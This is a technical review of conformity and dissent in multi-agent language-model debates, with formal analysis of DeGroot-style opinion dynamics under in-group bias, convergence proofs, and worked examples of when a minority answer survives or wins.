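The green energy question has no correct answer, so neither minority was right or wrong. The asymmetry resembles the pull towards a model's prior. If it also appears on factual questions, a right minority's answer will be much more likely to survive when the model already leans towards it. But the right answer is least likely to start in the minority on those questions.

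### Overturning the majority after a debate

Even if a correct minority keeps its answer throughout the discussion, the majority can still outvote it at the end. One remedy is a rule for deciding when to follow the minority instead. Such a rule protects the final decision but doesn't stop agents from abandoning minority answers during the debate.

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,754 debates about questions in science, mathematics, common sense and facts. In each debate, three agents from different providers answered alone, then discussed the question for two rounds. Of these debates, 686 (39.1%) still ended in a two-to-one split, so dissent survived much more often than among the code judges. The prompts may partly explain this, since they gave each agent its own role, one of which called for resisting conformity.

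The minority was right in 175 of the 686 splits, or 25.5%. Always choosing correctly between the majority and the minority would have raised accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%. But it is hard to tell which minorities to trust, and each wrong reversal of the majority cancels out a right one.

He and colleagues trained a small classifier, made of many decision trees, on 22 features of each debate. Some record behaviour, such as who changed position, who introduced new arguments and how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning. For eight others, GPT-4o rated the quality of the arguments without seeing the correct answer. The classifier estimates the probability that the minority is right and overturns the majority only when that probability is high enough.

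They compared this rule with an arbiter, for which GPT-4o read the whole debate and chose the answer itself.

| Rule for split votes | Right reversals | Wrong reversals | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.16 points |
| GPT-4o as arbiter | 70 | 94 | −1.37 points |
| Trained classifier | 39 | 9 | +1.71 points |

The arbiter rescued more correct minority answers than the classifier did, but it also overturned many more correct majority answers. He and colleagues suggest that the arbiter, GPT-4o, tends to miss the same things the debaters miss. It may also intervene too often. It reversed 164 decisions and the classifier reversed 48, so some of the classifier's advantage comes from reversing fewer decisions.

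The classifier's gain is modest, and it recovered only 22.3% of the correct minority answers. The gain may also be somewhat overstated, because the researchers set a separate threshold for each of the six question sets using the same predictions on which they measured the gain. With one threshold for all the sets, the gain fell to 1.08 points, even though they chose that threshold to maximise it. The classifier did best on school mathematics, where all 11 of its reversals were right. On WinoGrande it made only one reversal.

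A rule like this works only if some agents still hold a minority answer. If a debate has already made the group unanimous on a wrong answer, there is no other answer to switch to and no disagreement to signal a possible error.

### Choosing which agents to read

Another approach is to control which peers each agent reads during the debate. This amounts to setting some weights in the influence matrix to zero in each round. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) built DEAR, a system that learns to do this.

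After each round, DEAR measures how similar each pair of agents is in its conclusions and reasoning. A small program uses these similarities to choose which peers' answers go into each agent's next prompt, and a second adjusts how randomly each agent generates its next reply. Both programs learn by reinforcement, with a reward that depends on whether the debate's final answer is correct, while the language models stay unchanged.

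With Qwen3-8B, DEAR improved accuracy on average, while using fewer tokens than ordinary debate:

| Method | Mathematics | Question answering | Tokens per mathematics problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote without debate | 65.2% | 68.2% | 4,500 |
| Ordinary debate | 65.3% | 65.5% | 33,500 |
| DEAR | 72.3% | 73.7% | 10,900 |

The researchers trained DEAR on one set of mathematics problems and one set of science questions, but most of the gain came on other sets. DEAR also beat ordinary debate with newer models. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, its average accuracy on mathematics was 62.6%, compared with 49.3%. That comparison did not include a plain vote, so it doesn't show whether debating was better than voting.

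When Wu and colleagues removed parts of DEAR one at a time, removing the choice of peers hurt performance most, whether agents then read all the others or none. So the benefit depends on selecting useful peers, not just on reducing contact.

They present DEAR as a remedy for blind conformity, in which a minority abandons its own reasoning to match the majority. Their main results measure accuracy. DEAR protects the group's decision, but it is unclear whether it also preserves dissent, because accuracy can improve without any minority surviving longer. For example, a system that stops a mistaken agent from reading misleading peers could reach the right answer sooner and end in complete agreement.

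### Keeping opinions apart for longer

Some remedies aim to preserve disagreement. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, tested three such remedies on groups of 25 agents that discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or political ideology for ten rounds. The agents ran on three small open-weight models and played characters such as a nurse or a shop owner. Their starting stances were balanced between the two sides, and a separate model scored the stance in each message.

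For every group, the researchers also ran the same agents alone, with each agent reading only its own previous message. The variance of the agents' stances fell by 44% on average when they ran alone and by 70–86% in groups, depending on the network. Groups ended with less variance than the matching solo agents in 98 of 108 comparisons. As with the code judges, much of the loss occurred without peers, but here contact with peers clearly increased it.

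In 53 of the 108 runs, every agent that still held a stance ended on the same side instead of settling on a compromise, and in 21 of those runs all the agents held the most extreme position. Averaging can't bring a group that starts balanced around neutral to agree on an extreme.

The three remedies work through the prompts and the procedure:

- **Private replies.** Each agent writes one reply for itself and another for the group, and the prompt tells it to lean on its own view. This is similar to increasing its self-weight.
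- **Balanced arguments.** The software hides names, merges near-duplicate arguments and brings back earlier arguments for a side that has almost vanished. It asks each agent to answer twice, with the two sides in opposite orders, and accepts a change only if both answers move in the same direction. An agent that stays put for two rounds also has to consider a case for the other side.
- **Role-based reasoning.** Each agent starts from the everyday concerns of its character, and the prompt tells it that the number of people who agree is not a reason.

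None of the three remedies prevented the loss of variance, but balanced arguments reduced it the most. On average, the variance started at 0.57 and ended at 0.11 without a remedy, compared with 0.23 with balanced arguments. The number of runs in which every agent with a stance ended on one side fell from 53 to 5. But even with balanced arguments, the variance fell to half of its starting value in 91 of the 108 runs, about one round later than without a remedy.

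Fadel and colleagues point out that a remedy might preserve disagreement just by making agents less responsive to good arguments. These remedies protect dissent for a while, but the topics have no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether this is the reason or whether the remedies improve decisions. The balanced-arguments procedure also used the scoring model to help decide which changes to accept, and the same model then measured the result.

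### Checking answers before agents read each other

The simplest way to keep a minority answer is to record it before the debate starts. Later rounds can't remove it, so anyone checking the group's decision can still use the original disagreement as a guide.

Shu tested how much this timing matters with an imperfect check that ran each program on a fixed 20% of its tests. Shu replaced one judge's verdict with the check's result, and repeated this for each of the seven judges. Replacing one verdict can change a majority decision only when the vote is 4–3. On the blind votes for the 291 programs, the check changed the decision in 8 of 2,037 replacements, and all eight changes were corrections. After one or more rounds of debate, it changed no decisions.

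Those eight corrections involve only two programs, so the direct gain was tiny. In the full set of 600, the check raised accuracy on the 98 narrow splits by an average of 5.8 percentage points. The uncertainty range ran from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 12.6, so this effect may be due to chance.

A check that can overrule the whole panel can change a verdict even when the vote isn't close, so it matters which verdicts it is allowed to overrule. When Shu let the partial tests overrule the panel only on narrow blind votes, they corrected the verdicts on two programs and introduced no errors. When the tests could overrule any verdict after the debate, they made one correction and two new errors. These counts are too small to show much on their own. The GPT-4o arbiter's 94 wrong reversals are stronger evidence that overruling a panel after a debate is risky.

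Early checking also has to happen before agents are asked to reconsider, because reconsidering without peers removes most of the disagreement too. Fadel and colleagues likewise recommend collecting judgements before agents interact. In their groups, 62–69% of the total fall in variance had happened by the second round, the first in which agents read each other's responses.

Adding a verifier late in a debate can fail to improve accuracy. Becker and colleagues added an agent that listed unsupported claims after the others had stated their solutions, just before the final vote. It changed 2–25% of the final answers but never raised accuracy. A one-sentence warning from the start that the agents' extra information might be unreliable worked much better. When all three agents had a false passage, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points under a final vote, and it did not significantly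 reduce accuracy when the passage was true. The warning works by making agents less ready to accept a false source, so it would work the same way for an agent with no peers.

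## In-group bias as a change to the averaging rule

Agents that favour their own group can still average what they read, as long as they move less towards outsiders. To add such a bias to the DeGroot update, it helps to write the update as a sum of moves:

x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + W_i1 [x_1(t) − x_i(t)] + … + W_in [x_n(t) − x_i(t)].

This gives the same result as before because each row of W sums to one. Each agent j that agent i reads pulls i's opinion toward its own by the gap between their opinions multiplied by the weight W_ij. A bias can then strengthen or weaken each pull separately without changing W.

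### Bias that depends only on the gap

Alvim, Gaspar da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-Agent Model for Opinion Evolution under Cognitive Biases*, replace each gap with a function of the gap, β_ij(x_j − x_i). The function can differ for every pair of agents. They distinguish four kinds of reaction to disagreement:

- A receptive but resistant agent moves towards the other opinion, but by less than the gap.
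- A malleable agent moves by the whole gap or more.
- An agent whose reaction backfires moves away.
- An insular agent doesn't move.

These are reactions before weighting, so a malleable agent that gives another agent a weight of 0.1 may still move only a tenth of the way toward that agent's answer. Agents that use ordinary averaging are malleable in this sense, since β(x) = x.

One of the resistant reactions is a form of confirmation bias, β(x) = x(1 + δ − |x|)/(1 + δ), where δ is 0.0001. Gaps of 0.2 and 0.8 both produce a reaction of about 0.16, because the agent discounts the more distant opinion more heavily.

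Alvim and colleagues prove that a strongly connected group reaches consensus if every reaction is continuous and receptive but resistant. This holds even if W has no self-weight, because a resistant agent always keeps part of its own opinion. They also show that, with the same kind of reactions, a group that isn't strongly connected reaches consensus if and only if all its closed groups converge to the same value.

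Overreaction can prevent agreement. In one simulation, two agents start only 0.001 apart, but each moves past the other's opinion, and the gap grows to 1.

### Why the gap can't express loyalty to a side

Suppose opinions below 0.5 lean towards no and opinions above 0.5 lean towards yes. An agent at 0.4 reads the answer of an agent at 0.1, and an agent at 0.7 reads the answer of an agent at 0.4. In both cases the other opinion is 0.3 lower, but the first two agents are on the same side and the second two are on opposite sides. An agent with in-group bias should be more willing to move in the first case, and no function of the gap alone can distinguish the two cases.

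Paz and colleagues use this example to motivate their generalized-bias model, in which the size of each move can depend on the opinions themselves:

x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + Σ_j W_ij α_ij(x(t)) [x_j(t) − x_i(t)].

The bias factor α_ij is a number between 0 and 1, and it can depend on the opinions of everyone in the group. If it is always 1, the rule is ordinary averaging. Suppose instead that α_ij is 0.9 for agents on the same side and 0.4 for agents on opposite sides, and that each reader in the example gives the agent it reads a weight of 0.5. The agent at 0.4 then moves to 0.265, and the agent at 0.7 moves only to 0.64.

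The gap between two agents' opinions is inadequate for modeling in-group bias only when opinions define the groups. If agents belong to fixed teams, the model of Alvim and colleagues can already express in-group bias, because each pair can have its own reaction to the gap x. For example, an agent could react with β(x) = 0.9x to teammates and β(x) = 0.4x to everyone else. With fixed teams and constant factors, the generalized-bias model is ordinary averaging with a different W, so the original convergence theorem applies.

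A bias factor also changes how much weight an agent gives itself. Written as a weighted average, the new rule gives agent j a weight of W_ij α_ij(x) and gives agent i itself

W_ii + Σ_{j≠i} W_ij [1 − α_ij(x)].

Suppose an agent gives 0.4 of its weight to its own answer, 0.3 to a teammate's and 0.3 to an outsider's. If it halves the outsider's weight and adds the difference to its own, the weights become 0.55, 0.3 and 0.15. The teammate's weight is now twice the outsider's but hasn't changed, so this kind of in-group bias makes agents less responsive to outsiders without making them follow their teammates more.

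### When biased agents still agree

Paz and colleagues require the bias factors to meet three conditions:

- Continuity: small changes in opinions cause only small changes in α_ij.
- Attention: if agent i reads agent j and they disagree, α_ij is above zero.
- Reluctance: every agent reads at least one agent for which its bias factor is below 1.

They prove that if these conditions hold and the influence graph is strongly connected, all the agents converge to the same value. This kind of in-group bias therefore can't keep a disagreement going forever. If the question has a yes-or-no answer and the final value isn't exactly on the cut-off, one of the answers eventually disappears.

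Reluctance ensures that agents have self-weight, because if α_ij is below 1, the rest of W_ij goes back to agent i. The similar condition on W_ij in the paper's version of the original theorem doesn't ensure self-weight. An agent that already has self-weight in W doesn't need to be reluctant.

*Un Modelo Generalizado para la Dinámica de Opiniones en Redes Sociales* (Paz Paternina, 2026), a master's document by the paper's first author, states the theorem more simply. In that version, the bias factors are strictly positive, each agent takes its own opinion into account, and the graph is strongly connected.

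### A short proof

The proof of the theorem is short and adapts the one by Alvim and colleagues. It requires the attention condition, a continuous update rule, and some self-weight for every agent, whether from W or from reluctance.

Suppose the agents haven't agreed yet, and let M be the highest opinion. An agent below M stays below M, because its new opinion averages its own current opinion with others that are at most M. An agent at M that reads a lower opinion drops below M, because the lower opinion has a positive weight.

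Because the network is strongly connected, at least one agent at M reads an agent with a lower opinion, so the number of agents at M falls by at least one each round. At most n − 1 of the n agents start at M, so the highest opinion drops within n − 1 rounds. By the same argument, the lowest opinion rises within n − 1 rounds.

The range between the highest and lowest opinions therefore keeps shrinking, and its limit is zero. Suppose instead that it levels off at some R > 0. Since all opinions stay between 0 and 1, the group must repeatedly come arbitrarily close to some list of opinions, x*, whose range is R. Starting exactly from x*, n − 1 rounds would bring the range below R. Because the update is continuous, the same is true when the group starts close enough to x*. But the range never falls below R, which is a contradiction, so R must be zero. Since the highest opinion never rises and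 the lowest never falls, all the opinions converge to one value.

This kind of argument also applies to rules other than averaging. Mueller-Frank (2015), in *Reaching Consensus in Social Networks*, considers any continuous rule under which an agent's new opinion is strictly between the lowest and highest opinions it observed. Such rules lead to consensus in strongly connected networks, even if agents use different ones.

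### Gaps in the published proof

Paz and colleagues' proof has two problems. One of its lemmas assumes that every link in the graph keeps a positive weight after the bias factors are applied. The attention condition guarantees this only for agents that disagree. If agents 1 and 2 hold the same opinion, α_12 may be zero, and if agent 1 reads only agent 2, it is temporarily cut off from the group. The short proof isn't affected because it doesn't use links between agents that agree.

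The other problem is more serious. The published proof relies on the opinions getting closer to their average in every round, which isn't always true. For example, suppose four agents in a ring start at 1, 0, 0, 0, and each reads only the agent before it (agent 1 reads agent 4). Agent 2's bias factor is 0.9 and the others' are 0.1. This example meets all three conditions. After one round, the opinions are 0.9, 0.9, 0, 0, and the sum of their distances from the average has risen from 1.5 to 1.8. The theorem is still correct, but it needs a different proof. The short proof uses the range instead, which falls in this example from 1 to 0.9.

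Paz and colleagues make a related slip when they show that their model includes the resistant reactions of Alvim and colleagues. They set the factor α_ij to β_ij(x_j − x_i) divided by the gap, and to 0 when the opinions are equal. For β(x) = x/2, the factor is ½ at every nonzero gap but 0 at a gap of zero, so it isn't continuous. The conclusion again still holds, because the short proof only requires the update to be continuous, and it is, since the factor at a tie is multiplied by a gap of zero.

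### What continuity prevents

An example from Alvim and colleagues shows how agents can stall before they agree if the update rule is discontinuous. Two agents start at 0 and 1, and each reads only the other. If the gap between them is at most 0.5, each moves halfway toward the other. If the gap is larger, each moves by only an eighth of the amount by which it exceeds 0.5.

In the first round, each agent moves by 0.0625, which leaves a gap of 0.875. Every round removes a quarter of the gap's excess over 0.5, so the gap approaches 0.5 without reaching it, and the agents settle near 0.25 and 0.75. If the gap did reach 0.5, each agent would move by 0.25 and they would agree in one round.

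The jump matters here because the bias factor falls towards zero just before it. A jump between two positive values doesn't prevent agreement if every agent also keeps some minimum self-weight. Suppose the factor is 1 for agents on the same side of 0.5 and 0.5 for agents on opposite sides. No link loses more than half its weight, so after enough rounds every opinion contains at least some fixed share of every earlier opinion. The proof of the original theorem then works with a smaller share ε. Lorenz and Lorenz (2008) also point out in *On Conditions for Convergence to Consensus* that agreement doesn't require continuity.

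Continuity in each round also doesn't guarantee consensus if the rule changes over time. In one of their examples, agents give each other positive weights that depend continuously on the distance between their opinions, but the drop in weight beyond a distance of 1 gets steeper every round. Two agents that start 8 apart never get closer than 4. The generalized-bias model excludes this case because its bias factors depend only on the current opinions, not on the round.

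### Progressives, moderates and conservatives

Paz and colleagues illustrate the model with six agents discussing the statement "free markets promote prosperity". Opinions below 0.45 are progressive, those from 0.45 to 0.55 are moderate, and those above 0.55 are conservative. Two progressives or two conservatives give each other's opinions full weight, a bias factor of 1, while a progressive and a conservative use a factor of 0.5. Factors involving moderates lie in between, so that no factor changes abruptly when an agent changes group.

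The paper defines the factor piece by piece, with a separate formula for most pairs of groups. All the pieces fit into one expression,

α(x, y) = 0.75 + 0.25 s(x) s(y),

where x is the reader's opinion and y is the opinion it reads. The function s is −1 for progressives and 1 for conservatives, and it rises in a straight line from −1 to 1 across the moderate range.

The six agents start at 0, 0.75, 0.1, 0.48, 0.52 and 1, which makes two progressives, two moderates and two conservatives. These are their bias factors at the start:

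| Reader | Progressives | Moderate at 0.48 | Moderate at 0.52 | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressives | 1 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| Moderate at 0.48 | 0.85 | – | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Moderate at 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.71 | – | 0.85 |
| Conservatives | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1 |

The outer groups show in-group bias, but the moderates don't. The moderate at 0.48 gives progressives a factor of 0.85 and its fellow moderate only 0.71. An agent at exactly 0.5 gives everyone 0.75. The factor measures how strongly an agent favours one side of 0.5, and the change from one side to the other is gradual across the moderate range. A model of three groups that each favour their own members would need a different function.

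In the published example, the agents read only some of the others, and they converge to a moderate opinion. A simpler version shows the bias at work. Suppose all six agents read each other and give everyone, themselves included, a weight of 1/6. Without bias, they would all reach the average, 0.475, in one round. With the bias factors, they need longer:

| Agent | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
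|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.287 | 0.403 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.613 | 0.544 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.312 | 0.409 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.448 | 0.439 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.514 | 0.494 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.676 | 0.562 |

The range falls from 1 to 0.39 and then to 0.16. Agent 4 changes from a moderate to a progressive in the first round, and agent 2 changes from a conservative to a moderate in the second. Agent 2's former allies then start to discount it a little, and its former opponents discount it less than before.

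### Two errors in the case study

The update rule printed for the case study multiplies each weight by x_i − x_j instead of x_j − x_i, so agents would move away from the opinions they read. In the version where everyone reads everyone, agent 1 would go from 0 to −0.287 in the first round, which is outside the opinion scale. The reversed sign is almost certainly a misprint, since the paper's general formula has the right sign and its agents converge. *A Constraint Opinion Model* reuses the general formula with the correct sign.

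The other error affects whether the theorem applies. Paz and colleagues write that the case study meets their conditions if each agent is connected to a member of another group. But agents can change groups. Once they are all progressives or all conservatives, every bias factor is 1, so no agent is reluctant and any self-weight has to come from W.

Even two agents may never agree under this rule. Suppose each gives all its weight to the other, and they start at 0.1 and 0.5, so one is a progressive and the other a moderate. Both bias factors are 0.75 and the gap is 0.4, so each moves by 0.3, to 0.4 and 0.2. Both are now progressives and count each other fully, so they swap opinions every round from then on.

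Giving each agent a little weight on its own opinion fixes this. If that weight is 10%, their opinions still cross every round, but once both are progressives, the gap between them shrinks by a fifth per round and they converge to 0.3.

### Agents that take turns

The theorem also assumes that all the agents revise at once, a limitation that Paz Paternina acknowledges. In many debates between language models, agents take turns instead.

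Aranda, Betancourt and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness and Consensus in an Asynchronous Opinion Model for Social Networks*, study a model in which one agent at a time reads one other agent's opinion and moves its own a fraction of the way towards it. The fraction may change over time. They prove that a strongly connected group reaches consensus if the fraction stays between two fixed limits, one above 0 and the other below 1, and the agents use every link often enough. Using each link at least once in every 100 steps, for example, is sufficient, but using each link infinitely often isn't, because the waits between uses could keep growing.

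The bias factors in the case study are never below 0.5, so they reduce any fraction by at most half. If the unbiased fractions are all above 0 and below 1, the biased ones stay within fixed limits too. These agents would therefore still reach consensus under a fixed speaking order that regularly uses every link. This argument fails if the bias factors can get arbitrarily close to zero.

### How long agreement can take

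The theorem sets no limit on how long agreement takes, and a bias can delay it far beyond the length of an ordinary debate. Suppose two agents start at 0 and 1 with the confirmation bias described earlier, and each splits its weight equally between itself and the other. At first, the bias reduces the weight they give each other's opinions to about a ten-thousandth of normal. After five rounds the gap between them is still 0.997, so anyone who stopped the debate there would conclude that they were never going to agree. After ten rounds the gap is 0.90. The agents then start to give each other much more weight, and three rounds later the gap is 0.44.

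Agreement can also slow down near the end. Suppose two agents each give all their weight to the other, and the bias factor is half the gap between them. This meets all three conditions, but the agents influence each other less as they get closer. If they start 0.5 apart, the gap is 0.07 after 10 rounds and 0.009 after 100. With a constant factor of ¼, the gap would halve every round and be below 0.001 after nine.

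Such delays are limited if the bias factors never fall below some positive minimum and every agent keeps a minimum self-weight. The range must then shrink by at least a fixed proportion over each block of rounds, as it does with fixed weights. For language model agents, it is therefore useful to know how much weight they give the outsiders they discount most, because the average discount could be moderate even if one link is almost cut.

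The theorem doesn't give the final value either. When bias factors depend on opinions, the final value generally can't be calculated in advance from a fixed list of social influence weights. In the version of the case study where everyone reads everyone, the average stays at 0.475 only because the weights are equal and any two agents always discount each other by the same factor. Without such symmetry, the theorem guarantees only that the agents will agree on a value between the lowest and highest starting opinions.

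## When in-group bias changes which answer wins

In-group bias can change which answer a group agrees on, even when it can't prevent agreement. The effect depends mostly on which side has the bias. If both sides discount each other equally, the minority's answer can last much longer before it loses, but if only the minority discounts outsiders, its answer can win.

### Seven agents against three

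Ten agents are enough to show the difference. The calculation applies the DeGroot update directly and does not come from a published paper, though one of its results matches a published formula.

Seven agents start at 0 (no) and three start at 1 (yes). Each side is a team with a fixed label. Each majority agent gives a total weight of a to the three minority agents, and each minority agent gives a total weight of b to the seven majority agents. Teammates start with the same opinion and read the other team in the same way, so they always move together. If the majority is at x and the minority at y, one round gives

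new x = x + a(y − x)

new y = y − b(y − x).

Subtracting one from the other gives

new gap = (1 − a − b)(y − x).

The gap therefore shrinks by the same factor every round. The majority's moves are always to the minority's moves as a is to b, so the two teams divide the original gap in that ratio. They meet at

a/(a + b),

which is the minority's share in the final opinion. (This requires a + b to be above 0 and below 2.)

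Without bias, every agent gives a weight of 0.1 to each of the ten agents, including itself. Then a = 0.3 and b = 0.7, so the gap disappears after one round. All ten agents are then at 0.3 and answer no.

### Four patterns of bias

Suppose some agents multiply the weight they give each outsider by an out-group discount of s = 0.1. Each agent's weights must still sum to one, so a biased agent can either give all the freed weight to its own team or scale up all its weights after the discount in proportion, including those of outsiders. In the two one-sided rows of the table, the biased agents give the freed weight to their own team.

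| Who discounts outsiders | a | b | Final opinion | Gap left after each round | First round with a unanimous answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0% | 1 (no) |
| Both, freed weight goes to own team | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 90% | 12 (no) |
| Both, all weights rescaled | 0.041 | 0.189 | 0.18 | 77% | 4 (no) |
| Only the minority | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.81 | 63% | 3 (yes) |
| Only the majority | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 27% | 1 (no) |

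When both teams give the freed weight to their own members, a and b shrink by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The bias slows agreement but doesn't change the final opinion. This also applies to constant bias factors in the model of Paz and colleagues. Each agent in that model keeps the freed weight for itself, but a team's average opinion is the same whether its members keep that weight or share it.

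Rescaling hurts the minority because majority agents start with more of their weight on their own team. After the discount, a majority agent has 0.7 of its weight on its own team and 0.03 on outsiders, so rescaling gives outsiders 0.03/0.73, or 4.1%. A minority agent has 0.3 on its own team and 0.07 on outsiders, so outsiders get 0.07/0.37, or 18.9%. Minority agents therefore keep 27% of their original weight on outsiders, while majority agents keep 14%.

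*How Homophily Affects the Speed of Learning and Best-Response Dynamics* (Golub and Jackson, 2011) derives a formula that gives the same result. In its model, links run both ways and each agent gives equal weight to everyone it is linked to, so each team's share in the final opinion is proportional to its total number of links. If agents link to themselves, every teammate, and each outsider with a probability of 0.1, the three minority agents have an expected total of 3 × 3.7 = 11.1 links and the seven majority agents have 7 × 7.3 = 51.1. The minority's share is then 11.1/62.2, or 0.18. When both teams have the same link probabilities, the larger team always has more links in total, so this kind of bias can't reverse the decision.

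### When the minority wins

One-sided bias can make the minority answer win. If only the minority discounts outsiders, the majority still moves towards yes at the normal rate, while the minority hardly moves. If minority agents give outsiders a fraction s of their normal weight and shift the rest to their own team, the minority's final share is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7s). This is above one half when s is below 3/7, or about 0.43. If they instead rescale all their weights to sum to one, s must be below 9/49, or about 0.18.

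When both teams are biased to different degrees, the discounts partly cancel. If each team gives the freed weight to its own members, the ratio of a to b is

(3 × the majority's discount) : (7 × the minority's discount).

A minority with a discount of 0.1 facing a majority with a discount of 0.5 would therefore have a final share of 1.5/2.2, or 68%. If the majority also used 0.1, the minority's share would return to 30%. A smaller minority needs a greater imbalance in bias between the groups to win. For example, one agent against four unbiased agents wins only if its discount is below 0.25.

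In the extreme case, the minority ignores outsiders (s = 0) and the majority has no bias. The minority is then the only closed group, so everyone converges to the minority's answer. The majority reaches 0.30 after one round and 0.51 after two, at which point all ten agents answer yes.

One-sided bias can rescue a correct minority answer, but it makes a wrong one just as influential.

### What a short debate can hide

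Many debates last only two or three rounds, which may be too few to show whether a minority answer will eventually win or lose. When both teams discount outsiders and give the freed weight to their own members, the minority is still at 0.81 after three rounds and drops below 0.5 only in round 12. A debate that stopped after three rounds would end with the vote still at 7 to 3.

After two rounds, the vote is also 7 to 3 if both teams rescale or if only the minority is biased, so the same vote can precede a final opinion of 0.30, 0.18 or 0.81. The opinions behind the votes are more informative. By then, the majority's opinion is 0.06 or 0.07 when both teams are biased, but 0.49 when only the minority is. In the latter case, the average of all ten opinions is already 0.61, so averaging the stated probabilities would give yes while a vote would give no.

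The speed of agreement alone doesn't show which answer is winning. Golub and Jackson propose estimating this speed from the gap between the two groups at several times, since the logarithm of the gap falls in a straight line. In the two-team calculation, the slope of that line gives a + b but not their ratio. Weights of 0.03 and 0.07 close the gap by 10% per round regardless of which team has the larger weight, but the final opinion is 0.3 in one case and 0.7 in the other. To predict which answer wins, a researcher also needs to measure how far each team moves.

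A delay can itself produce a wrong decision. Golub and Jackson analyse a vote in which most agents start with the right answer, but the right answers are concentrated in the smaller group. Suppose the same two teams of seven and three vote on a question whose answer is yes. All three members of the smaller team and three of the seven in the larger team start with yes, so an immediate vote gives the right answer by 6 to 4.

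If both teams discount outsiders by s = 0.1 and spread the freed weight evenly among their own members, the larger team averages mostly its own opinions at first, and its members are at 0.45 after one round. All seven then vote no, and the group is wrong by 7 to 3. The larger team doesn't get back above 0.5 until round 6, and everyone eventually settles at 0.6. Without bias, all ten would be at 0.6 after one round. Here, a short debate with in-group bias is worse than either an immediate vote or a much longer debate.

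### Labels that don't match answers

In the examples so far, all or most of the agents who started with yes were on the same team. If the team labels are unrelated to the starting answers, in-group bias has little effect on the final opinion. When both teams start with the same average opinion, the final opinion is that average, whatever a and b are.

For instance, suppose three of ten agents dissent, two on one team of five and one on the other. The teams' averages are 0.4 and 0.2. If the members of each team have equal influence on one another, the final opinion must lie between these averages, so no pattern of bias between the teams can make yes win.

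The bias doesn't protect dissent for long either. With s = 0.1 on both sides and the freed weight spread evenly within each team, the teams are at 0.39 and 0.21 after one round, and everyone answers no. If each agent instead keeps the freed weight for itself, the last dissenters don't switch until the third round, because they give more weight to their own opinions and not because other agents support them.

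Golub and Jackson similarly distinguish the traits that determine who listens to whom from the traits that determine starting beliefs. Disagreement lasts only if the two are related. Among language model agents, then, labels such as model family or persona matter most when they predict the agents' starting answers. Model family may well predict them, since copies of one model tend to make the same errors.

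An experiment with people suggests that linking answers to identity can have a large effect on whether a group agrees to change its answer. In *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, Ehret, Constantino and colleagues (2022) rewarded participants for coordinating their choices around the time of the 2020 US elections. Once each group had settled on a choice, the researchers created pressure to switch to another. Groups whose options had neutral labels switched rapidly, but those whose options had partisan political images kept disagreeing and earned less as a result, although the images didn't change how choices were rewarded. The groups that disagreed might have agreed eventually if the experiment had run longer. The images also tied identity to the options, so people may have been loyal to an option rather than discounting what outsiders did.

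### Copying and following the majority

The reversal also occurs when answers aren't numbers and agents copy each other at random instead of averaging. An answer's chance of winning is then the total influence of the agents who start with it. So when only the minority is biased, with s = 0.1, its answer wins in 81% of runs instead of 30%.

But the reversal depends on majority agents moving toward the minority's answer. Suppose each agent adopts whichever answer has more than half of its weight. Minority agents then keep their answer if b is below 0.5, which requires only s below 5/7. Majority agents also keep theirs, because they still have 70% of their weight on their own team. The bias therefore preserves the minority answer, but that answer still loses the vote 7 to 3.

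The green energy experiment by Mehdizadeh and Hilbert fits this pattern better than averaging. Its "no" agents were harder to move than its "yes" agents, which makes one side less responsive, much as in-group bias does, although it isn't in-group bias. Under averaging, a stubborn "no" minority should gradually shift the others to "no". But moving a "yes" agent usually took far more opposition than a 20% minority could provide.

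### When agents drop the people they disagree with

In-group bias can also affect whom agents continue to read. *Opinion dynamics on biased dynamical networks* (Wang and Wu, 2024) studies a network in which agents sometimes copy a random neighbour and sometimes change their links. A link between agents who disagree breaks with probability k_d, and a link between agents who agree breaks with probability k_s. One of the two agents then links to a random new agent. In-group bias means k_d is larger than k_s.

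If the two probabilities are equal, an answer held by j of N agents wins with probability j/N. In-group bias lowers this chance for an answer held by fewer than half of the agents and raises it for one held by more than half.

This result is compatible with the case in which a biased minority wins, because everyone in Wang and Wu's model has the same bias, and an agent that loses a link replaces it. When links change much faster than opinions, their formula for the mix of links gives exactly the same values of a and b as rescaling, with s = k_s/k_d. Their model therefore matches the pattern in which both sides discount outsiders and rescale, except that an agent's group is whoever shares its current answer.

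That difference lowers the minority's chance of winning. With s = 0.1 and three of ten agents holding yes, the minority is about twice as likely to lose a member next as to gain one. An agent that switches answers also joins the other group, so if the minority shrinks to two, it becomes about three times as likely to lose a member as to gain one. Applying the large-network formula to ten agents gives the minority about a 12% chance of winning, down from 30% without bias. With fixed teams and random copying, its chance would be 18%.

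The effect fades as agents update their opinions more often relative to how often they change their links. In simulations with 100 agents, k_d = 0.6 and k_s = 0.3, an answer's chance of winning was again close to j/N when about half or more of the steps were opinion updates. In most language model debates, agents revise their answers every round and the software decides who reads whom, so the effect would probably be small. It could matter more in systems that let agents choose their own contacts.

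### Minorities that never move

A minority that never changes its answer is the extreme case of one-sided bias. Averaging predicts that the answer of even one such agent will win if the others are connected to it and don't keep giving weight to a fixed answer of their own. In a group of ten where the other nine weight everyone equally, that agent would bring them above 0.5 in seven rounds.

A pull towards starting opinions limits this power. Suppose ordinary agents start at 0 and give their starting opinion a weight of λ_0 = 0.2 in every round, as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. They settle at 0.29 if 10% of the group is committed permanently to 1, at 0.44 if 20% is, and at 0.55 if 30% is. Their opinion rises smoothly with the committed share, but their yes-or-no answer flips when that share passes 25%.

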